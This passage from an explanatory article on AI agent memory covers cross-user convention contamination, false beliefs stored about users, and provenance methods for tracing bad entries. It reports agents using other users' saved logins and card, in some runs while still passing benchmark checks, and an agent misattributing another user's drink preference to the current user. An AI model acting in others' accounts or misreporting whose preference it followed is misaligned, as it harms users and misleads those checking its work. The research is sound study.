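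A narrower comparison used the same guidance in both conditions and changed only what happened to it afterwards.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded (%) | Guidance stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, web shop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, web shop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding guidance was the best method in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B. On ALFWorld, it scored 98.0% with Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes reflections on its attempts, and 97.3% with discarded guidance. On the science tasks, it scored 56.3% when it stored both records and lessons, and 54.1% with discarded guidance. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

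The advantage may partly depend on settings that happen to suit these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues varied four settings with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and for each one, the default performed best of the values tested. When old outcomes lost 1% of their weight per logged task instead of 0.2%, success on ALFWorld fell from 96.0% to 87.3%.

The results also don't show that error reproduction was the cause. Discarding a faulty lesson stops the agent from reading it again, and that alone could explain the whole gain. The loop is still possible, because temporary guidance affects what the agent does and the record of those actions stays in memory.

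Checking lessons before storage had inconsistent effects. In the web shop, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson for an agent that stored only lessons. But success fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when the researchers added the approved lessons to the system that otherwise discarded guidance. Even lessons that pass a check may be less useful than guidance written for the current task.

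### Why agents still need lessons

An agent that discards all guidance has to work out even reliable rules again each time. Zhang and colleagues don't regard raw records as a permanent answer either, because records grow without limit and it is hard to combine parts of several old tasks into a solution for a new one.

Retrieval also gets worse as the memory grows. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system at IBM that draws one to three lessons from every task. Before consolidation, most of the accumulated lessons were near-duplicates. If an agent runs into the same difficulty in five tasks and writes a note about it each time, a search that returns the five closest notes may return only those.

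IBM's system merges two lessons only if following one amounts to following the other, and it keeps the rest unchanged. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons from 147 AppWorld tasks, and merging reduced them to 191 guidelines. With all 191 in its prompt, the model's success rate on new tasks rose from 79.8% to 89.3%. An earlier version of the system condensed the lessons into 12 general rules, which read well but raised success by only 2.9 points. Most of the 191 guidelines came from a single lesson each, and summarisers tend to drop details that appear only once.

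This is consistent with the puzzle results, because IBM's system built its guidelines once from a fixed set of tasks and didn't repeatedly rewrite its own output. It also kept the specific lessons that repeated rewriting tends to erase.

A large set of guidelines isn't best for every model. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. The gap between the last two scores is about seven tasks out of 168, only a little more than the five that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise.

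Accumulating experiences without merging them can also fail. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, found that such a memory helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory. Their own system merges overlapping experiences and resolves conflicts by stating when each one applies, and it improved results on software repairs and two sets of web tasks. Such conditions would have limited the desk lamp advice to tasks that need a lamp. The form of memory may hardly matter on easy tasks. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), agents solved nearly every ALFWorld task with either a playbook or stored facts and specific lessons, though they averaged slightly more actions with the playbook (9.0 compared with 8.1).

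A wrong lesson can survive even careful merging. One of IBM's most frequently derived guidelines was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent took the first page to be the last and failed a task that it had completed without memory. The system recorded how many lessons supported each guideline but had no way to mark a guideline as wrong, so the researchers rewrote this one by hand. In the new version, the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty.

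## One user's convention applied to another user

When an agent serves several people, an entry that is right for one user can be wrong for another, much as the lesson about dividing prices by ten was right for pens but not for staplers. *No Attacker Needed*, by Yang and colleagues, measures how often this happens when nobody intends harm.

In one of their cases, a user asks an agent for the five most frequent lab tests in a hospital database. The list is for a clinical dashboard, so the user asks the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests too. The agent writes a query that covers both the lab table and the microbiology table, and stores the question and the query in a memory that all users share. Another user then asks only, "what are the top five frequent lab tests?" The agent reuses the stored query and returns a list that includes cultures. The correct answer is chloride, creatinine,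 potassium, sodium and hematocrit.

The first user got the right list, and the record of that job is accurate. The record causes harm only when the agent applies it to a question unrelated to the dashboard. The second user sees five plausible names and has no reason to suspect that a colleague's request influenced the selection.

### Meaning, data transformation and procedure

Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination by what the convention changes. Semantic contamination changes what a request means, as in the lab test case. In another example, one user takes "last year" to mean the past 12 months, and the agent then uses that meaning for everyone instead of the calendar year.

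Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted the number of a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asked for another patient's count and got "nonzero" instead of 1.

Procedural contamination changes the steps the agent takes. In a simulated Slack workspace, the agent counted the activity of one user's colleagues but skipped messages with links, on the grounds that such messages are usually automated. The user approved. The agent later skipped messages with links for another user, who wanted a ranking by all messages.

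The types overlap. For example, a rule that counts each patient only once when ranking medical procedures is classed as procedural, but it is a single expression in the database query and could equally be classed as a transformation.

### Runs with and without the stored interaction

Both systems tested ran on GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about patient records by writing code. Each entry in its shared memory holds a past question, the background knowledge the agent used and the code that answered it. For a new question, the agent retrieves the four most similar entries and uses them as examples. The researchers ran it on two public collections of intensive-care data, MIMIC-III and eICU.

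The second system, from a framework called MURMUR, manages channels and messages in the Slack-like workspace. Everyone's past conversations with the agent stay in its context rather than in a separate memory bank.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 source conventions: 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks and compared the agent's behaviour with and without the source interaction in the shared state. The table shows the percentage of later runs that the stored interaction changed.

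| What the convention changes | Slack | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 83.3 | 59.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformation | 20.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Procedure | 66.7 | 44.4 | 63.6 |
| All types | 57.4 | 59.6 | 70.7 |

The overall figures correspond to 31 of 54 runs on Slack, 59 of 99 on MIMIC-III and 87 of 123 on eICU. Each pair of convention and task had three runs at the least random setting, so the 276 runs cover only 92 different cases. The low figure for transformations on Slack corresponds to 3 of 15 runs.

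### Why these are not everyday rates

The researchers wrote each convention to cause an error in a later task, and they kept only later tasks that the agent solved with a clean memory. They also made retrieval almost certain. The source interaction added a fifth record to EHRAgent's memory, the agent read four of the five, and the source question closely resembled the later one.

In a working system, an answer is contaminated only if memory holds a conflicting convention, the search returns it and the agent follows it. Suppose 5% of questions conflict with a stored convention, the search returns that convention half the time, and the agent then goes wrong in 60% of cases. Contamination would affect 1.5% of questions (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6). The first two rates are invented, and the experiment measured only something like the third.

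Even that third number may be too high. Adding a fifth record can push one of the original four out of the agent's prompt, which could change an answer regardless of what the new record contains. A control run with a harmless fifth record, like the harmless edits in MemDoctor, would have separated the effect of this displacement from the effect of the new record's content.

It is also debatable whether some of the changes on Slack were errors. GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the convention, which is easier to establish than whether the later user was worse off. One convention begins "In our workspace, the #general channel is reserved for official announcements only." A new employee who read that would reasonably apply it to everybody. The agent did too, and posted another user's survey in #random, although that user had asked for the channel with the most members, which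 was #general.

The experiment doesn't show how long a convention lasts, because the researchers reset EHRAgent's memory after each trial. Without the resets, the damage could spread. If the agent stored the second user's question about lab tests with the two-table query, the new record would no longer mention the dashboard, and a third user's agent would find what looks like an ordinary solved example.

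### Removing conventions before storage

Yang and colleagues also tested a cleaning step called Sanitized Shared Interaction. Before the system stores an interaction, GPT-4o rewrites it to keep the core task, facts and useful solution steps, and to remove local definitions, formatting preferences and personal workflows. If GPT-4o can't separate the two, the system stores nothing. In the lab test case, cleaning would remove the sentence about cultures from the question.

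Cleaning reduced contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

The cleaner's prompt tells it to remove rounding, month-only dates, counts of unique items, amounts in thousands of dollars and zero-or-nonzero labels, all of which occur in the test conventions. The prompt also lists "for documentation" and "for billing" among the phrases that often introduce a local instruction, and many of the test questions use such phrases. Conventions that users express in other ways might get past the cleaner more often.

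The results also don't show how much useful information cleaning removes. A cleaner that stored nothing would bring the contamination rate to zero, but the agent would then learn nothing from one user that could help another.

### Why stored code keeps the convention

Deleting the text of a convention is enough to remove it on Slack, where it exists only in the conversation. EHRAgent's memory stores the convention in both the question and the code, and the cleaner mostly changes the question. After cleaning, the record in the lab test case would pair a plain question about lab tests with a query that still counts cultures. This could make the mistake harder to spot, because the deleted sentence was the only explanation for the second table.

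In one failure, the source user asked for the size of the change between a patient's first and last breathing-rate measurements, ignoring its direction. The agent's code instead subtracted the lowest of all the readings from the highest. Cleaning removed the request to ignore direction but left the code unchanged. When a later user asked for the ordinary change, the agent reused the code's structure and answered 26, although the correct answer was −1. Readings of 18, 40, 14 and 17, for example, would give both numbers.

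The code in this case was already wrong for the first user, since the size of a change from 18 to 17 is 1, not 26. The memory carried over this programming mistake along with the first user's preference, and removing the preference from the text made the mistake look like the standard solution.

The effect of cleaning on the two databases varied by type. Each cell gives the contamination rate before and after cleaning, in percent.

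| Dataset | Meaning | Transformation | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 |

A rounding rule is usually contained in one function call, and the agent drops the rule if it writes its own code instead of copying the example. Yang and colleagues think the agent copies examples more often on MIMIC-III because the database has 17 tables and more than half of the queries combine at least three of them. That would explain why similar transformation rules almost disappeared on eICU but not on MIMIC-III.

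They argue that procedural conventions shape the whole program, so even a code-cleaning tool could not find a line to remove. That claim is too strong for some of their own examples. The rule to count each patient once appears in the query as COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id), and a program could flag that expression when the cleaned question doesn't ask for unique patients. The breathing-rate code would be harder to catch, because nothing in it is unusual by itself.

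Another suggested option is to write new code from the cleaned question instead of reusing the old code. This removes anything hidden in the old solution, but the agent also loses the worked example, which is most useful on the complicated databases where it copies the most.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Contaminated runs on eICU almost always ended in a silent error, meaning a confident wrong answer. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer because the borrowed code crashed or returned nothing. A user notices a missing answer and can ask again or check the query.

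The gap between the two databases is therefore wider than the overall rates suggest. About 35% of all MIMIC-III runs ended in a wrong answer that looked normal, compared with nearly 71% on eICU. Although eICU is the simpler database, its rate was higher because inherited code was more likely to run there.

### Other people's records and newer models

Later experiments with newer models cover related problems, though they don't repeat this test. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied passwords in a shared memory. Their agents worked in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, and ran on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol.

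When one store held 763 logins from 99 users, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. The agents seldom used these logins. A DeepSeek model did so in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. This supports the suspicion that error rates are far higher in a test that guarantees the agent will retrieve a single misleading record than in ordinary use.

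The agents did much worse when the researchers replaced the user's own login with another person's and presented it as a record from the user's earlier sessions. Each of the seven models used the other person's login in at least 28 of 35 runs. When the user's own login was also present, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 with the DeepSeek model and from 31 to none with Sonnet. In the store that six agents shared, having a correct entry alongside the wrong one gave similar protection.

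Naming the owner helped almost as much. So and colleagues compared notes that began "Earlier session for [name]" with otherwise identical notes that omitted the name. Including the name reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The name's position also mattered. A tag at the end of the line eliminated misuse with Grok 4.7 but only reduced it from 31 to 28 runs with Sonnet. When the label wrongly named the current user as the owner, misuse returned in 13 of 35 runs with DeepSeek and 19 with Sonnet.

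Success scores can hide this kind of error. In 29 runs, the agent acted in another person's account and still passed the benchmark's official check. In one, it bought the right earbuds with the other person's saved card.

Passwords may be an easier case than conventions. An agent can see that a username doesn't match the person it is working for, but nothing in a query that counts cultures shows which user's convention it follows. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents other users' preferences, which are closer to conventions. They labelled the preferences with their source and told the agents to treat them only as hints.

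Some agents followed other users' preferences anyway. In one case, the current user's memory listed extra ice in a milk tea, but another user had once ordered the same drink hot. The agent ordered it hot and described this as the current user's own preference. Such misuse occurred in about 3.4% of the failed tasks in which agents had seen other users' preferences. The highest rate was 10.7%, with Gemma 4 on coding tasks, where the preferences were mostly naming rules. These percentages give only a rough idea of how often misuse happens, because they exclude successful tasks and a language model did the auditing.

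Hu and colleagues propose sharing procedures but not the values that go into them. A shared record might contain an instruction to look up how the user likes a drink served, and the agent then finds "extra ice" in that user's own memory. On the service tasks, this method outperformed sharing labelled preferences by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points across all four models tested. For lab tests, the same method would store a reminder to check which tables the user wants to include.

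### Labels for where an entry applies

A scope label states for whom, or under what conditions, the system may use an entry. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, built a memory with four scopes. An entry can belong to one user working with one agent, to one user with any agent, to one agent with any user, or to everyone. For each entry e, they require

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

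Aud is the audience allowed to read the entry, G is the set of user-agent pairs for which the entry is valid, and D is the set of pairs that can see it without a breach of privacy. Ordinary access control covers only D. For example, a convention about lab tests contains nothing private, so D could include the whole hospital, but G would still exclude people who want the standard definition.

The experiment used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Users stated preferences for a summary document, such as its filename and date format, only in the first round. With four scopes, the agents later satisfied 80% to 90% of these preferences, compared with 11% when one global memory held everything. Task success also rose slightly more with four scopes, by 13 to 16 points over no memory, compared with 11.5 points with the global memory.

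In the experiment, agents given the wrong user's scoped entries passed as many tasks as before but satisfied only 21% to 33% of the preferences. A team that monitored only task success would have missed the mix-up.

These four scopes don't fit every convention. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule for one team has to apply either to a single user, which is too narrow, or to everyone, which is too wide. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a team scope and lets a search return an entry only if the entry's scope permits it, however similar the entry is to the question.

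A team label would not fully solve the lab test case either, because the convention was meant for a dashboard, and the same user might want the standard list for another purpose the next day. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes entries with "use when" and "avoid when" conditions. After the agent uses an entry, a model checks whether the situation was suitable and can add a new "avoid when" condition if it wasn't.

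Labels also don't determine what a question means. In *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), "token" can mean a piece of text or a login credential, depending on who asks. The best memory system answered 37.7% of such ambiguous questions correctly, though the benchmark includes only questions that a simpler system had failed.

Some products now also separate personal memories from shared ones. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a database agent that saves corrections and filters as either personal or global memories, after asking the user. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced that its coding assistant would keep personal preferences separate from facts about a repository, which apply to all the repository's contributors.

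Ding and colleagues state a general rule that a write to shared state may keep or narrow an entry's scope but must never silently widen it. Anthropic's agent for Slack has moved toward this rule. *What Claude Tag remembers* described a memory that made everything learned in public channels automatically available across the workspace. In a later version of the documentation, Anthropic distinguishes notes for one channel from notes for the whole workspace. The agent can still save a convention from a data engineering channel as a workspace note, and it will then use that convention in the analytics channel. Anyone in a channel can ask the agent to list and correct its notes there, but people who get a plausible top five have little reason to ask.

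## Mistaken beliefs about users in consumer assistants' memory

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember each user separately, so one person's conventions shouldn't affect another person's answers. But an assistant can store something false about a user. Suppose a woman asks for a nut-free birthday cake recipe because a colleague is allergic, and the assistant stores that she has a nut allergy. It may then leave nuts out of every recipe it gives her.

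### Saved notes, inferred profiles and old chats

An assistant can store what a user asks it to remember, infer a profile from past chats, or look up old conversations when a new question seems related, and ChatGPT does all three. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a saved memory is a separate item that the user requested or that ChatGPT saved on its own. ChatGPT also maintains a broader summary, which can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many conversations and updates this memory without the user asking.

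Claude saves individual topics during a chat, on request or on its own, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans it can also search past conversations, and each search appears in the chat. Gemini keeps the instructions a user saves. It also uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights". Some users can connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history to Gemini.

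| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | Saved memories and a summary that may omit things | Every stored topic | Saved instructions and past chats |
| How to correct it | Edit a saved memory or the summary, or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic, or tell Claude | Edit the instructions, or delete chats |
| After the user deletes a chat | A saved memory from that chat may remain | Topics from that chat remain | Gemini stops using the chat; Google doesn't specify what happens to existing insights |

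ChatGPT and Gemini can also list sources under a reply, but these lists aren't fully reliable. OpenAI warns that its list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label "Your saved info" sometimes appears by mistake.

Android Authority found an unreleased Gemini setting called "Personal snapshot", which asks Gemini "What do you know about me?" and lets the user correct the reply. This would let users look for mistaken beliefs about themselves, but the model generates the reply and may leave some of those beliefs out.

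### Deleting the chat about the cake

If the woman deletes the chat about the cake, the false allergy may still be in ChatGPT's saved memories. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring up the information less often but doesn't delete its source.

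Claude's memory entries now remain after users delete the chats they came from, so users have to delete the topic from memory themselves. An older version of Claude's memory updated a single summary every day and removed information from deleted chats.

Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it. If the same information is in a connected app, the user also has to disconnect that app. If the user leaves the app connected and deletes only the email or photo containing the information, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

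Deleting only the memory can also fail, because the old chats remain. If a ChatGPT user deletes everything in the summary, turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, much as an agent can relearn a deleted lesson from its old records.

### The Half Moon Bay sign

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to all of a person's past chats. Shortly afterwards, the software developer Simon Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture showed the dog in the costume, with a large sign in the background that read "Half Moon Bay" (Willison, 2025, *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*).

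Willison lives in Half Moon Bay, California, but he hadn't asked for a sign. ChatGPT said it had added one to suit the setting and because he had mentioned being there before. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the town being named in his stored profile and not in his request.

Willison got ChatGPT to print that profile by asking for the text under its headings. The entry about his home cited conversations from June to October 2024 about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had concluded that ChatGPT kept such a detailed summary and added it to the context of every new chat.

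The same fact also spoiled an experiment in which Willison gave ChatGPT an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out the location. He then realised that ChatGPT could get his location from earlier chats, so he had to start again.

He removed the sign by telling ChatGPT to "ditch" it, which corrected one image but didn't change the profile. At the time, the only ways he found to limit the profile's influence were turning the feature off or archiving individual chats. OpenAI's current instructions list archived chats among the places a user has to clear, so archiving may no longer be enough.

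### Five ways to be wrong about a user

Willison had worried that joke requests, such as asking ChatGPT to pretend to be a Russian walrus, would distort his profile. The profile reflected that request well, stating that he sometimes asks for entertaining personas but expects practical content. It also described him as an avid birdwatcher, based partly on pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. Willison didn't dispute the description, but someone who only finds pelicans funny could have produced much the same evidence.

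An assistant can treat a user's hypothetical as fact if the stored note leaves out the user's doubt. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers test the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. After the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

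An assistant can record a colleague's nut allergy as the user's own. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives the example of a memory that the user has depression and takes the antidepressant Lexapro. If the original chat was about the user's brother, the assistant could base the user's health advice on the brother's condition months later. Claude doesn't store health information by default, which reduces this risk, but users with a real allergy then have to keep mentioning it.

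The fourth kind of mistake is that the assistant treats a temporary state as permanent. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for dinner recommendations in Singapore, then returns home to California and asks for takeout that is still open. ChatGPT recommends places open in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's new memory to account for the passage of time. For example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into one that the user went there in July 2026. But if the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update would replace a note that was accurate when written with a false one.

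Facts with no known end date, such as a job title or address, are harder to keep current. The assistant can learn about a promotion only if the user mentions it or a connected source shows it. It then has to find and replace the old title.

The Half Moon Bay entry was true and needed no correction, but it should not have been used for a picture of a dog. Willison wanted memory he could limit to a project, and OpenAI added this option in August 2025. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, and Google lets users turn personalization off for a single chat.

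### HaluMem's separate tests

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured where such errors arise in six memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. It did not test the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its dataset contains 20 fictional users, 30,073 rounds of dialogue, 14,948 facts to remember and 3,467 questions.

The researchers checked each memory operation separately, because a wrong answer could mean that the system had stored a false fact, failed to update an old one or misused a correct one. After each conversation, they compared the new entries with the facts the system should have stored, and checked whether it had updated facts that had changed. They also asked questions that the system needed its memory to answer. GPT-4o scored the results, which the table gives in percent.

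| System | Facts stored correctly | False remarks ignored | Facts updated correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
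| Zep | not available | not available | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

The false remarks are statements by the assistant that the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark as one of the supportive friends. MemOS stored 55% of such remarks as facts about the user. Memobase stored only 19%, but it also missed most of the facts it should have kept.

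Longer histories made this worse for some systems. When the researchers added unrelated dialogue to bring each user's history to about a million tokens, MemOS stored 71% of the false remarks. Mem0 stored only 12%, but it also stored only 3% of the real facts.

None of the systems made a wrong update in more than 1.2% of cases, but they usually made no update at all. A missed update doesn't always leave an outdated fact in memory. Chen and colleagues found that systems often couldn't update a fact because they had never stored the original version. Users would notice problems more directly in the systems' answers, of which 15% to 30% were wrong and another 18% to 35% were missing, depending on the system.

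Many of the inaccurate entries didn't need to be stored. Mem0's entries scored 61% for accuracy overall, but those that matched a fact on the researchers' list scored 86%. The rest, about a third of the total, must therefore have averaged about 14%. They account for roughly three quarters of the inaccuracy, so a more selective memory could have avoided much of it.

Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which had the best scores for storing, updating and answering. Because the users are fictional, the results don't measure how common these errors are among real people.

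### What a good memory is worth

Memory saves users from repeating themselves and can make answers much more useful. In OpenAI's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With the user's camera, housing and two flash models in memory, it recommends a specific trigger for one flash and warns that the other needs a different part.

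ChatGPT's memory has also improved. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) reports that its score on OpenAI's test of factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026. The test measures whether ChatGPT uses a fact when it should, so it doesn't cover cases like the sign, where it used a fact when it shouldn't have.

Knowing more about a user doesn't always help an agent. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, including experts and seniors. When GPT-6 Astra could see the user's profile, it wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for seniors. Its completion score on information tasks fell by 0.027 on average and by 0.070 for seniors. On tasks that required an action, the score rose by 0.028, but the uncertainty range included zero.

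These profiles were accurate, so the loss for seniors came from how the agent used them. A general description of a person may also be less useful than a specific fact, such as which camera they own.

### Replies that strengthen a false profile

An assistant's own replies can make a false belief look better supported. Suppose it tells a user who has no nut allergy, "Since you can't eat nuts, try this pesto with sunflower seeds." She thanks it and asks how long to cook the pasta. She hasn't confirmed the allergy, but a later search of the chat will find the assistant's statement that she has one and no objection from her. HaluMem's results for false remarks suggest that many systems would store the allergy.

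Her silence is weak evidence that she has the allergy. Suppose users say nothing 95% of the time when a remark of this kind is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Under the rule for updating odds from the Mt. Moon case, one silence multiplies the odds of an allergy by about 1.6, and five independent silences would multiply them by about 10. But these silences aren't independent, since a user who ignored the remark once will probably ignore it again.

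*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studies a related loop, in which an agent with persistent memory leads people to reveal more about themselves. A language model simulates the user, working from 24 personal attributes, a list of household members and a summary of what it has already told the assistant.

The simulated user must never contradict its attributes, so it can reveal a true profile piece by piece but can't go along with a false assumption the way a busy person might. The experiment is therefore better suited to studying privacy than to studying how false beliefs grow.

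### Why a hidden inference lasts longer

A user can catch a visible false entry by reading it, or by noticing a strange reply and tracing it to the memory. If the assistant's inference about the user is hidden, the user can detect the mistake only through a strange reply.

Suppose the assistant uses the false allergy in every chat, and the woman has a 1% chance per chat of noticing something odd and correcting the memory. The formula from the price example then gives an average of 99 affected chats before the correction. If she also reads her memory page once every 20 chats on average and spots the false entry 80% of the time, her chance of correcting it rises to about 5% per chat, and the average falls to about 19 affected chats.

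The 1% may be too high, because many effects of a false belief don't look odd. A recipe without nuts is still a good recipe, and the woman never sees the recipes the assistant left out. A senior who gets a short answer can't compare it with the longer one an expert would have received.

An assistant can reveal a belief about the user by stating it in the reply. In OpenAI's camera example, ChatGPT begins by listing the equipment it remembers, so a user who had sold the camera would notice the error at once. Willison praised Claude's search of past chats because users can see when it looks something up. Gemini lets some users regenerate a reply without personalization. This is a simple version of running a request with and without a stored entry, but people will seldom try it unless they already suspect a problem.

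The best time to show an entry is probably when the assistant saves it. If the woman saw "has a nut allergy" right after asking about the cake, she would remember that it was her colleague's allergy. A year later, she might not know where the entry came from. Claude shows a notice like this for sensitive topics, if the user has allowed it to store them.

A hidden inference is also harder to remove because it may rest on many chats. Willison's profile listed him as active on 8 of the last 7 days. The error was harmless and probably came from how the system counted days, but he had no entry to open and correct.

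### When the assistant can send email and buy things

Users read an assistant's advice before anything happens, but an assistant that acts can skip this check. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the details of an action. In the nut example, the assistant might leave almond milk out of a grocery order, or email a restaurant about an allergy the woman doesn't have.

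Consumer assistants can already use memory when they take actions. When Cowork, Claude's feature for delegating tasks, runs in the cloud, it shares memory with ordinary chats. Gemini Spark can use personal information while it works in a remote browser or on a remote computer. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as unexpected purchases, and tells users to supervise it closely.

Actions also create more copies to correct. Spark saves files on the remote computer, and these can contain personal information that it used for a task. Deleting Gemini chats doesn't delete these files, so the user has to clear them separately. The restaurant also keeps its copy of the email, even if the woman changes her settings.

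The email could become new evidence for the false belief. If the assistant's memory draws on her mailbox, it may later find the email, which mentions the allergy. Because the email came from her account, it would look like her own statement, although the assistant wrote it.

*nanoMuse* (2026), a paper on an open-source personal agent, stresses the need for approvals because such agents will send, pay, delete and sign things, and some of these actions can't be undone. An approval helps only if the request shows the assumption behind the action. A user with no nut allergy may quickly approve "Send this email to the restaurant?", but "Tell the restaurant that you have a nut allergy?" gives her a chance to object.

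Making an agent ask more questions isn't enough to improve how well it completes requests. When *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the model's completion score on the simulated users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

*nanoMuse* also proposes that anything a person wrote should outrank anything a model wrote. If the woman had once noted that she eats nuts, the note would override the inferred allergy. But people rarely write down that they don't have an allergy, and the rule would fail if the system mistook the assistant's email for her own words.

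## Tracing a bad entry and removing what came from it

Suppose the woman in the nut example finds the false allergy in her assistant's memory and deletes it. The meal plans, shopping lists and emails that the assistant based on the allergy are still there, and the assistant can read them again. To remove them, somebody has to know what came from the bad entry. Computer scientists worked on this problem for databases and reasoning programs decades before language models, and in 2026 several groups adapted their methods to agents.

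### Provenance, lineage and withdrawn beliefs

The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance, in 2013. Its data model has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with an origin, such as a supplier's quote or a plan file. An activity takes place over time and can use entities and generate new ones. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, is responsible for an activity. In the price example, the activity is the step that uses the quote and generates the plan file, and the purchasing agent is responsible for it.

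PROV records use and derivation separately. A step that opened the quote and wrote the plan file may have ignored the quote, so the file doesn't necessarily derive from it. PROV can also record that an entity has become invalid, but it doesn't specify what should happen to anything derived from that entity.

A database can work out derivation by itself, because it knows exactly which query produced each result. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguish the rows that explain why a result appears from the places where its values originated. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write such dependencies as formulas. Suppose a supplier is on the approved list if it has both a quote q and a contract c, or if it has a past invoice v. The provenance of its place on the list is

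q × c + v

The formula multiplies pieces of evidence that are needed together and adds alternatives. Withdrawing the quote sets q to 0, which leaves v, so the supplier stays on the list. Withdrawing the invoice as well makes the formula equal 0, and the supplier comes off the list.

Truth maintenance systems do similar bookkeeping for a program's beliefs. In Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), each belief has one or more justifications that list the beliefs it rests on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. For example, "200 pens cost 2,400 dollars" might rest on "a pen costs 12 dollars" and "we need 200 pens". If the program withdraws the price, the total goes "out", and so does any belief left without a valid justification. Doyle's system keeps the old justifications, so it can restore a conclusion if the beliefs supporting it return.

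Doyle's system also rules out circular support, where two beliefs support each other but neither has an independent reason. This would help when a budget table copied from a plan file seems to confirm the plan.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that labels each conclusion with the minimal sets of assumptions that are enough to establish it. A total might carry the label {quote, quantity} or {invoice}. If the quote turns out to be wrong, the label immediately shows that the invoice still supports the total. The program can also compare rival sets of assumptions side by side, much as Hearsay-II kept rival hypotheses on its blackboard. The drawback is that n assumptions have 2^n possible sets, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions.

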